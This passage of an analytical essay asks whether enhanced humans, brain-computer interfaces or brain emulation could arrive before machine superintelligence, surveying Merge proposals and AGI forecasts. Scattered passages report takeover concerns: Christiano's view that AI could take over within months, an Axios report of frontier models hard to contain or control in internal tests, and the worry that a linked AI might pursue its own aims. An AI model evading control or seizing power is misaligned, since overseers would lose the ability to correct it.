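A decades-long halt would have to survive many changes of government and continued improvements in computer hardware and AI methods, which could make secret projects cheaper. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call for monitoring and strict enforcement, and cite treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as partial precedents. They accept that the countries in the agreement might have to use military force against a country determined to continue development. Their recommendation may be right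 even if governments are unlikely to follow it, but a forecast of which technology comes first has to account for how unlikely that is.

### Whether enhancement would weaken the motive to build AGI

Enhancement might also help bring about a halt. Many people justify building AGI by its potential benefits to humanity, such as curing cancer. Benson-Tilsen argues that a credible plan to get those benefits from more intelligent people would make the risks of AGI harder to defend. If he is right, enhancement could help before any enhanced child grew up.

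Readers of *New cause area* doubted that developers think this way. One wrote that people are trying to build AGI because they think they can, not because they worry about a shortage of people with high IQs. Another said developers expect AGI to be cheaper and more controllable than the smartest possible humans, and to arrive much sooner. A third thought society would be unlikely to give up AGI if it could build it first, even after enhancement had shown AGI was unnecessary.

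Benson-Tilsen replied that the justification matters most when someone proposes a strong global ban. A company asked to stop on its own can say that its competitors would carry on. This excuse doesn't work against a ban that covers everyone, so opponents have to argue that AGI is worth having. He wants to be able to answer that people could get the same benefits on a reasonable timescale without it. He was not confident about any of this. In the *FAQ* he guesses that the effect on developers is "presumably not very large", because many of them probably want money, power or status and would find another justification.

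His answer is more plausible for voters and politicians than for developers, but timing weakens it for both groups. AI companies can point to useful results now, while the cures that enhanced scientists might discover are at least a generation away, so a cancer patient has little reason to see the two as substitutes.

The reader who raised the 20 to 25 year wait preferred to build a safe, aligned AI first, then use it to develop enhancement faster and more safely than people could alone. Benson-Tilsen rejected this because he thinks alignment is nowhere near being solved in time and that putting more resources into it hardly helps at the moment. Most of the disagreement is about whether alignment is likely to succeed soon enough for enhancement to wait for AI's help, which may otherwise never come.

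### Money for enhancement

Benson-Tilsen complains that a widespread belief in early AGI has left enhancement with too little money and too few people. He asks whether a newcomer would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation or the third working to speed up enhancement. The numbers are rhetorical, but the reasoning is sound, if limited. If every donor funds only the cause that looks most urgent, and nobody checks how the total is divided, slower projects can get almost nothing even when everyone agrees they deserve a small share.

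One reader of the *FAQ* replied that forecasts of early AGI have practically no effect on whether this research happens, because legal bans and social stigma hold it back. Benson-Tilsen answered that tens of people had cited early AGI to him as a main reason for thinking genetic enhancement would not help. That is decent evidence about the people he talks to, but they are probably far more interested in AI than the average geneticist or health official.

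Benson-Tilsen thinks the next dollar would do much more good if spent on a global ban or on enhancement than on alignment research, and he acknowledges that this is controversial. When a reader of *New cause area* suggested treating enhancement as a secondary strategy to hedge against uncertainty, he agreed that it should not become a top priority immediately and asked only that some people investigate it further. Another reader claimed that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity that works to reduce lead poisoning, can raise intelligence much more cheaply, for less than a dollar per IQ point. Benson-Tilsen thought that would be a fantastic use of money if true, but he wants many more exceptionally intelligent people, and the gains from removing lead end once the lead is gone.

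In 2026 enhancement received a funding round of its own. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026), which advises on grants paid for by Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, invited applications for work on "human self-enhancement and empowerment". It planned to distribute $2 million to $4 million in the round, about a tenth of the $20 million to $40 million it expected to distribute in total that year. Charities and companies could seek funding for technical research, or for philosophical research on how people should use the results. Benson-Tilsen is one of the round's recommenders, who assess applications and suggest grants but do not make the final decision.

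The Survival and Flourishing Fund described intelligence enhancement as an alternative path for humans to "keep pace with AI". That goal is more ambitious than those of Benson-Tilsen or Yudkowsky and Soares, who do not expect enhanced people to match a superintelligence. Applications closed on 8 July, and the fund expected to announce its recommendations by the end of November 2026. No list of recipients seems to have appeared by early December.

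## The case that people and machines merge

Some people think it will hardly matter which technology comes first, because humans and machines will join. If people could use a superintelligent machine as easily as they now use their own memories, nobody would fall behind. Silicon Valley calls this idea "the Merge". In *The Merge*, the journalist Ashlee Vance describes it as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one.

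The prediction depends on two conditions. First, the link between brain and machine has to arrive by the time machines become superintelligent, or soon enough afterwards that people still have some say in what happens. Second, the person has to add something to the pair. If the machine does all the useful thinking, the pair is effectively just a machine, and Shulman expected such partnerships to end up that way.

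### Kurzweil's dates

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has been giving dates for a merger for more than twenty years. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, his 2005 book forecast that by 2029 a machine would pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine's conversation from a person's. He expected the singularity in 2045. According to a Nautilus review of his latest book, he means a time when technology will "let us merge with the superintelligence" and expand human intelligence millions of times. This differs from the runaway self-improvement that Good described.

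AI Impacts reconstructed how Kurzweil arrived at 2045. He estimated that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations a second. By the early 2030s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ computations a second and the world to spend at least $10¹² a year on computing. That spending is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new computers would match all human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ computations a second, so the same spending would add a billion times humanity's total each year.

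This is a forecast of how cheap computing will become. It does not show that the computers will be intelligent or when anyone will be able to connect a brain to them. Kurzweil dates the connection separately. He told Fortune (2013) that in the 2030s devices the size of blood cells would travel through the bloodstream into the brain and link it to the cloud. MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* reports that he gave the same decade in a more recent talk, but described the devices as the size of molecules.

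Kurzweil has barely changed these dates. In 2024 he told the radio programme Science Friday that he still expected the singularity in 2045 and was keeping 2029 for the Turing test, though a machine would probably pass it sooner. Nautilus noted that his new book was a little vaguer about the singularity, putting it "some time in the 2040s". He now also gives 2029 for AGI. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him as expecting that systems in 2026 would remind people of AGI without convincing them, which describes the year fairly well.

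Kurzweil's forecast for machines looks much more likely to come true than his forecast for brain connections. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a California company that wants to get magnetically controlled particles into the brain through the nose. A cap containing magnetic coils would use the particles to read or stimulate neurons. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that the company has raised $27 million, is still experimenting on mice, and showed only a non-working mock-up of the cap. Kurzweil's deadline is the end of 2039, so he could still be right. But Subsense would have to go from mice to healthy human customers in thirteen years, and it plans to develop medical uses first.

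Even if all of Kurzweil's dates are right, machines become superintelligent before people merge with them. Penguin, which publishes his latest book in Britain, summarises his forecast as AI exceeding human intelligence by the end of this decade, becoming superintelligent during the 2030s, and connecting directly with human brains by 2045. For up to fifteen years, the world would contain superintelligent machines and few or no people who had merged with them. Kurzweil is optimistic about those years, but someone could accept his whole timetable and still worry that a superintelligence might not wait for people to catch up, or might not want to merge with them.

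### Musk and the speed of communication

Elon Musk wants people to merge with machines for safety. He founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, and in 2020 he described its mission as "If you can't beat em, join em" (Teslarati, *Elon Musk will update Neuralink progress later this Summer*, 2020). In April 2026, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, he described Neuralink's goal as "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis" (Roytburg, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, 2026).

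Neuralink's own stated aim is more modest. The Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* covers both Musk's testimony and the company's website, where the company promises to "restore autonomy to those with unmet medical needs". Sequoia Capital's *Neuralink*, a page on the investor's website, has a version of this statement which adds that the company will "unlock human potential tomorrow". So far Neuralink's implants let paralysed people control computers.

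In a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk said people are already cyborgs of a kind, because phones and computers act as an extra layer of the brain, but the connection to that layer is slow. He calculated that a person communicates less than one bit per second on average, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces that many words or symbols in a day. (A word carries several bits, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher, but still tiny.) For an AI that could communicate at terabits per second, he said, talking to a person would be "like talking to a tree". Neuralink's long-term aim is therefore to speed up the connection, which he thought might reach a megabit per second in about five years.

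A megabit is a million bits and a terabit is a million million. If Neuralink met that target in 2029, the implant would have narrowed the gap enormously, but the AI in his example would still be a million times faster than the person. A faster connection also wouldn't change how fast a person can make sense of data, which is the limit Bostrom pointed to. Musk partly conceded a similar point about output. He said that putting a thought into a few words may force people to work out what matters most, and that with a faster connection they would probably just become more verbose.

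Musk's other argument, which doesn't depend on speed, is that humans might be a "source of will". He suggested this when Fridman asked what use humans would be to a superintelligent species. The cortex, which handles planning, is much more intelligent than the older limbic system, which he takes to be the source of basic drives, yet it works mostly to satisfy those drives. He thought AI might serve people in the same way in a benign future.

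This may be a good description of a world in which alignment has succeeded, but it doesn't explain how an implant would create that world. The cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body and die together. An AI has no such reason to serve the person it is connected to, and a faster connection would let an AI with other aims influence that person faster. If the AI is already willing to serve, people can tell it what they want by typing.

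### Altman and Merge Labs

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, defines the merger much more loosely. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, he wrote that it had begun a few years earlier, because phones were directing what people did and search engines were determining what they thought. He said it might eventually involve electrodes in the brain, or "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". He reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley for the year of the merger fell between 2025 and 2075.

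This definition is so broad that the prediction can hardly fail, which also makes it little help in judging whether enhancement or superintelligence will come first. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots, but this has not made them more intelligent when they aren't using one, and it hasn't stopped developers from building machines that work without people. Altman himself still expected superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain–machine interfaces all to happen unless people destroyed themselves first.

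He also recommended a merger, calling it "probably our best-case scenario". He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so it would be better to have one team whose members care about each other's well-being. Without a successful merger, he thought, humans might only start up digital intelligence and then fade away. The argument depends on the merged parties wanting the same things. Neither a neural interface nor a friendly chatbot guarantees that, just as close trade and good communications have not always kept countries from going to war.

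Altman has softened the idea but kept to it. TechRadar quoted him in June 2025 as writing that "the merge happens slowly". According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech*, he told journalists that August that he would not have anything sewn to his brain, but would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. The Nation (2026) described this as hard to reconcile with his 2017 essay, in which he did not expect humanity to keep its present form for long.

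Altman also co-founded Merge Labs, which is trying to build the device he described. The company announced itself in January 2026, with OpenAI among its investors. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the company's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". Altman takes part in a personal capacity, alongside the entrepreneurs Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig and the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman. OpenAI is contributing AI models as well as money, and expects AI to speed up the research and interpret weak, noisy signals from the brain.

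Merge Labs raised $252 million in its first funding round according to Bloomberg, or $250 million according to TechCrunch's source (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs*, 2026). TechInformed repeated press reports that the deal valued the company at about $850 million. OpenAI did not disclose the terms.

Merge Labs wants to avoid pushing electrodes into the brain. Its founders told Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* that they would begin with ultrasound, which can reach many centimetres into the brain, whereas today's implanted electrodes reach a few millimetres. Norman said ultrasound can pick out details about a tenth of a millimetre across. A cube of brain tissue that wide holds a dozen or more neurons, so the company also wants to add proteins to the neurons to make their activity easier to detect with ultrasound. It has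 not disclosed how it would deliver the proteins. Core Memory presumed it would use gene therapy, and noted that no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain and that an adult dose would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

Blania, one of the founders, said the work would probably take many years and still carried a lot of scientific risk. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'*, reporting on an article in Nature, put the development time in decades. In mid-2026 Merge Labs was advertising for staff to build interfaces that use "molecules instead of electrodes", and it does not seem to have announced any results by early December. Blania also said he came to the idea by thinking about AGI arriving, possibly very soon, and that a device to help people use it was "equally important as AGI itself". If he is right about both timelines,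 the device will arrive many years after AGI.

Conduit, a company that trains AI models to turn signals from a headband into text, promises something sooner without a brain implant. In *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) predicted that within a couple of years people would talk to AI mainly with their thoughts, and that AI would feel like "a natural, joyful extension of you". She imagined a morning in 2027 when she puts on the headband and looks over the results of an AI agent that has been working on her research problem for over a day. The agent relabels the plots when she wishes the labels were clearer, and starts to investigate a particular mathematical technique when she wonders whether it might help.

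She calls this scene optimistic but highly plausible, and it makes the interface sound pleasant to use. But the machine did the research overnight without her, and she could have typed her contributions in a minute or two. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, a commentary that also favours merging, gives a better reason for wanting an interface. It suggests that people may need to merge with machines just to keep a collective understanding of a world that AI is changing. The interface would then help people understand and supervise the machines, even if it added nothing to the machines' own work.

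### What a person adds to a strong machine

Chess is the best-documented case of people working with machines that later surpassed them. In 1998, a year after the computer Deep Blue beat him, the world champion Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each player could consult a computer. The match ended 3–3. A month earlier, without computers, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess, so the computers seem to have erased much of his advantage.

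People who predict a merger have long cited a 2005 online chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Garry Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine could matter more than the strength of either the player or the computer.

Chess programs kept improving, however, and the person's contribution shrank. Correspondence chess, which gives players days for each move, still allows computer help, and nearly all top-level games now end in draws. The draws don't prove that the humans contribute nothing, because perfect play by both sides may well lead to a draw anyway. But it has become very hard to find evidence that a strong player improves on a good program running alone. The partnership's clear advantage lasted perhaps ten to fifteen years after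 Deep Blue's victory.

Chess has fixed rules and a definite winner, so the same decline might not happen elsewhere. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 on other kinds of work. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a substantial gain, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

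| Comparison | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better partner alone, all tasks | −0.23 |
| Same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| Same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| Same, tasks of deciding | −0.27 |
| Same, tasks of creating | +0.19 |

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73 per cent and people 55 per cent. Together they scored 69 per cent, because people sometimes overruled the AI when it was right. People also seemed to help more with creating something, such as text or images, than with choosing between given answers. But only about a tenth of the results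 came from creative tasks, and the gain there was small enough to be due to chance.

These experiments used much weaker AI than people have now, and in nearly all of them a person made the final decision. Some of the losses therefore come from a poor division of labour, which better training or design could fix. A team that always knew which partner to trust would do at least as well as its better member.

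A person working with a machine can do better than the machine alone only by being right where the machine is wrong, and such cases become rarer as the machine improves. Suppose a machine is right 73 per cent of the time and the person can catch half of its mistakes without introducing any new ones. The person adds 13.5 percentage points. If the machine is right 99 per cent of the time, the same person adds half a point. Someone working with a superintelligence would have very little to correct. A brain implant could speed up the person's responses but not make them more accurate.

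People could still contribute their preferences, since nobody else can be the authority on what a person wants. This is the sensible part of Musk's "source of will" argument, and it is a reason to keep people in charge of machines. But it doesn't make people the machines' intellectual equals, just as a client who says what they want from a building doesn't become an architect.

### Copying a whole brain

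Whole brain emulation would leave no biological brain to slow the machine down. It is the most complete merger possible, and the emulated person could in principle run faster or in many copies. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) divided the work into three stages.

The first is scanning. With present methods, technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices far thinner than a hair and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the images and marks the synapses, where neurons connect. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome.

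The second stage, modelling, turns the diagram into equations that describe how each neuron responds to its inputs. This requires information the images mostly lack, including how strong each synapse is, how it changes with learning, and how chemicals that spread through the tissue alter how whole circuits behave. The last stage is to run the model on a computer and connect it to a real or simulated body. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a fairly simple model of a human brain would need about 10¹⁸ operations a second, and a more detailed one 10²². The largest supercomputers passed the lower figure in 2022, so hardware may not be the main obstacle.

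Brain scanning has advanced quickly. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm with 302 neurons in 1986. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In April 2025 the MICrONS project released a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, which contains fewer complete neurons than the fly's brain but about 523 million synapses. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and is more than a million times larger than the mouse sample. Images of a whole human brain at the same level of detail would fill about two billion terabytes.

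Modelling is further behind. Nobody has produced a complete emulation even of the roundworm, four decades after biologists mapped its nervous system. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) describes a simple model of the fly's brain, built from its connectome, that correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated fly's body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. But its engineers decided which signals from the brain would trigger which movements, and the model could not learn. The simulated fly behaves somewhat like a real one but has none of the memories of the fly whose brain was mapped, and a person who hoped to survive as an emulation would need to keep their memories.

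Because of this gap, partial results could help AI developers first, as Bostrom expected. Suppose researchers learned from partial scans how the cortex learns, but could not measure the strengths of one person's synapses. They could not copy that person, but they could build an artificial network that learned in the same way and train it from scratch.

AI developers did not wait for the scans, and AI has so far helped brain scanning more than scanning has helped AI. Neural networks now do most of the tracing in the microscope images, which would take people far too long, although FlyWire still needed years of human labour to correct the errors. Better AI should make both scanning and modelling cheaper. This improves the prospects for emulation, but it also suggests that the first human emulation will come after human-level AI, and quite possibly because of it.

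Bostrom also doubted that getting emulation first would be safer. He saw some advantages in emulations, which would start with human motives, might be easier to understand than an artificial mind, and might bring more gradual change. But the world would then have to survive two dangerous transitions, first the arrival of minds that their owners could copy and speed up at will, and then the creation of a superintelligent AI, perhaps by the emulations themselves. If AI came first and went well, it could manage the arrival of emulation, leaving only one dangerous transition to survive.

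Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to superintelligent AI carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that the arrival of emulations carries a 15 per cent risk of its own. If emulations did nothing to make the later AI safer, the total risk of taking both steps would be 1 − 0.85 × 0.7, or about 40 per cent. Developing emulations first would be safer than going straight to AI only if they reduced the risk from AI to below about 18 per cent. Emulated researchers might achieve that, because they could work fast and be copied. But they might also be in more of a hurry, since they would face the same competition to build AI as everyone else and could do the work much sooner.

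## How near machine superintelligence is

Forecasts made in 2026 put human-level AI anywhere from 2027 to about 2050. Most don't give a date for superintelligence, which could follow human-level AI within months or take years.

### Forecasts up to the summer of 2026

In autumn 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so most of that 69-year gap must come from the wording.

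More recent forecasts predicted much earlier dates. The forecasting website Metaculus combines nearly 2,000 predictions about AGI, which it defines by four conditions. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the average forecast in February 2026 gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50 per cent chance by 2033. The median forecast had once been 50 years away.

In a survey of 59 AI safety leaders that month, the median year for a 50 per cent chance of AGI was also 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy, whether or not employers used it. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the latest was 2045. Some respondents would have given earlier dates if the question had left out physical work.

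The respondents were guests at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival. The 59 were those who agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. People who expect AGI to take a century seldom work on AI safety, so such a group tends to give early dates. Critics added that the organisers had drawn heavily on one intellectual circle. The survey is good evidence of what that circle believes, but not of what AI experts in general believe.

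A broader panel gave much later dates in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts by AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) of when a commercial system would outperform 90 per cent of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because a median date marks a 50 per cent chance, the experts' figures multiply to about a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

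The panel's forecasts for the near future already look slow. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks an AI can complete by the hours a human expert would need for them. When the survey opened, the best system could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80 per cent success. The typical forecast for the end of 2026 was between three and four hours. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

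In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. This record is a reason to give more weight to earlier dates for superintelligence, though 18 months of progress on measurable tasks cannot show whether AI will master every kind of work.

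### AI's share of AI research

In November 2026, several forecasters moved their forecasts sharply earlier after METR reported on Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR had spent 11 weeks examining the company's performance data, computing power, staffing and staff surveys, and had interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

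The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's team found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

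Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Models improve through better software and through more computing power for training. If each supplied half of the earlier growth and only software sped up, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If software had supplied two-thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

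Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that the rate of software progress is proportional to √(labour × computing power). Tripling that rate on the same computers would take nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she estimates four to nine times, then raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. That is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report, although people may overestimate how much a tool helps them.

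Anthropic has also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this does not mean they did eight times as much research. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed.

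If the acceleration feeds on itself, Cotra's simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project's forecast is nearly as early. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. By this they mean AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

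Less than three months earlier, the chance of this much acceleration by November was below 4 per cent in even the fastest version of their model. A surprise that large is a reason to expect machine superintelligence sooner, but also to distrust the model's new dates.

Other well-informed people moved in the same direction, though not all as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months.

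In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts most of METR's findings but not this conclusion. METR measured progress towards automating AI research, not whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon lead to AI that excels at everything else. People who expect a long wait mostly doubt that step. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments caused some of the acceleration. METR had ruled out only faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause.

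| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Autumn 2023 | AI better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI, by four conditions | 50% by 2033 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI able to automate over 90% of 2025 jobs | 50% by 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than most professionals at non-physical work | About 40% by 2050 |
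| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

These dates give rough odds for genetic enhancement. An even chance of AGI by 2033 implies a chance of about 10 per cent each year that it arrives, if it has not already. At that rate, a child born in early 2027 has about a 21 per cent chance of reaching the age of 15 before AGI, and about a 7 per cent chance of reaching 25. The expert panel's figures imply a yearly chance of about 2 per cent, which raises the child's odds to 73 and 59 per cent. Any gap between AGI and superintelligence would improve the odds under either forecast. Because the panel answered before METR's report and had already underestimated progress, the true odds are probably nearer the lower figures, unless something delays AI development.

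### How much of the definition AI has met

A superintelligence must, by definition, far outperform the best humans across a broad range of fields. AI comes closest in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In November, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

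These were among many such results. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. AI is therefore probably better than the best humans at proving theorems, and by the wide margin that superintelligence requires.

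AI does not yet have the breadth that superintelligence requires. In software, it does best when a program can easily check the result. On such tasks, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI can handle jobs about 20 times longer than in METR's tests. On tasks picked at random from the daily work of AI companies, it can handle only jobs two or three times shorter than in those tests. These estimates imply that AI can handle jobs 40 to 60 times longer when the result is easy to check than in ordinary work at AI companies. A superintelligence would not need to be equally good at everything, but it would have to outperform the best humans even in its weakest areas.

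Progress has also sped up on broader measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to past results on four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, mainly because of models trained to reason at length before answering.

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. According to the report, many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. Forecasts based on public models may therefore start from an outdated point. The report does not show that superintelligence already exists, because a model can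 be hard to control without being better than experts at law, management or biology.

### Whether AI only reuses human knowledge

Benson-Tilsen has a more basic objection to early dates. Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has built up, from fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. In the *FAQ*, he argues that AI developers have mostly copied crystallised intelligence that people produced with their own fluid intelligence. AI is skilled roughly where there is plenty of human work to learn from. He points out that it still needs far more examples than a person does to learn something, and that people remain better at creating good new concepts. Rapid progress could therefore stop short of AGI, because copying could not supply the fluid intelligence AGI requires.

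The mathematical results count heavily against the claim about copying. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years on the Unique Games Conjecture, said the AI had invented a completely new construction for its proof. There was no human proof for it to copy, and although it had learned techniques from human papers, human mathematicians do the same. AI also did not succeed mainly by searching for counterexamples, which might take less insight than proofs. Among the top 300 problems in djbinder's ranking, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the previous decade.

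A narrower version of the objection still holds. In mathematics, a computer can check a finished proof, so developers can train a system by letting it make many attempts and reinforcing the ones that work. Few other fields offer such a quick and reliable check. Nobody can run a thousand companies for ten years each to find out which management decisions were good. Proving an already stated conjecture is also different from deciding which questions are worth asking. None of these results shows that AI now learns from as few examples as a person does.

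Benson-Tilsen also expects AI to do little for the most important kinds of research, because coding was never what limited them. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast overall is evidence against this. But the estimate mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, so researchers may not be finding the ideas AGI still needs any faster. His warning against near-certainty about early AGI remains reasonable, but his explanation of AI's abilities no longer supports it well.

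### What could still lengthen the interval

Growth in AI computing power has already slowed. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Companies cannot keep multiplying their spending indefinitely, and chip factories take years to build.

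If superintelligence required chip sales with 1,000 times as much computing power as today's, reaching that level would take just under four years at sixfold annual growth and about seven and a half at 2.5-fold growth. Growth would have to fall to about 30 per cent a year for it to take 26 years. A modest slowdown therefore would not give enhanced children enough time, although a collapse in investment might. Better software could also reduce the computing power needed. On Cotra's assumptions, however, a hundred times as much research labour would speed up software progress only tenfold if the computing power for experiments stayed the same, so a chip shortage would slow automated researchers too.

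A technical barrier could last longer. In a 2025 survey, 76 per cent of AI experts thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The most likely barrier is the one Tadepalli describes, between automating AI research and excelling at work that is hard to judge. Automated researchers might find a way past it, but some knowledge takes time to gather however clever the researcher is, such as the results of a medical trial that follows patients for five years. This would delay AI much longer in some fields than in others, and a system without that knowledge might still exceed the best humans in most intellectual work.

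Regulation would delay superintelligence only if it restricted development as well as sales. Companies can use a model for their own research without releasing it, and Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would hide progress from the public without necessarily slowing it. The companies might also choose to slow down. Anthropic said it might, and a company that cannot trust its strongest models has a practical reason to limit the research it gives them.

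Support for slowing AI development now extends beyond campaigners. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and Christiano has also called for a pause. According to Axios's *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project's plan for reaching 2040 without superintelligence would slow research, make laboratories more open and spread power across more companies and countries.

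An agreed halt could in principle last long enough for enhanced children to grow up, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares pair it with enhancement. Governments could check compliance by inspecting data centres, tracking chips or destroying equal amounts of hardware on each side. But unless they also restricted chip production, hardware would keep accumulating. Developers could then resume with far more computing power than they had when they stopped, and might need less time to reach superintelligence than they would have needed before the halt.

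## Genetic enhancement: the size of the gain and the wait for children to grow up

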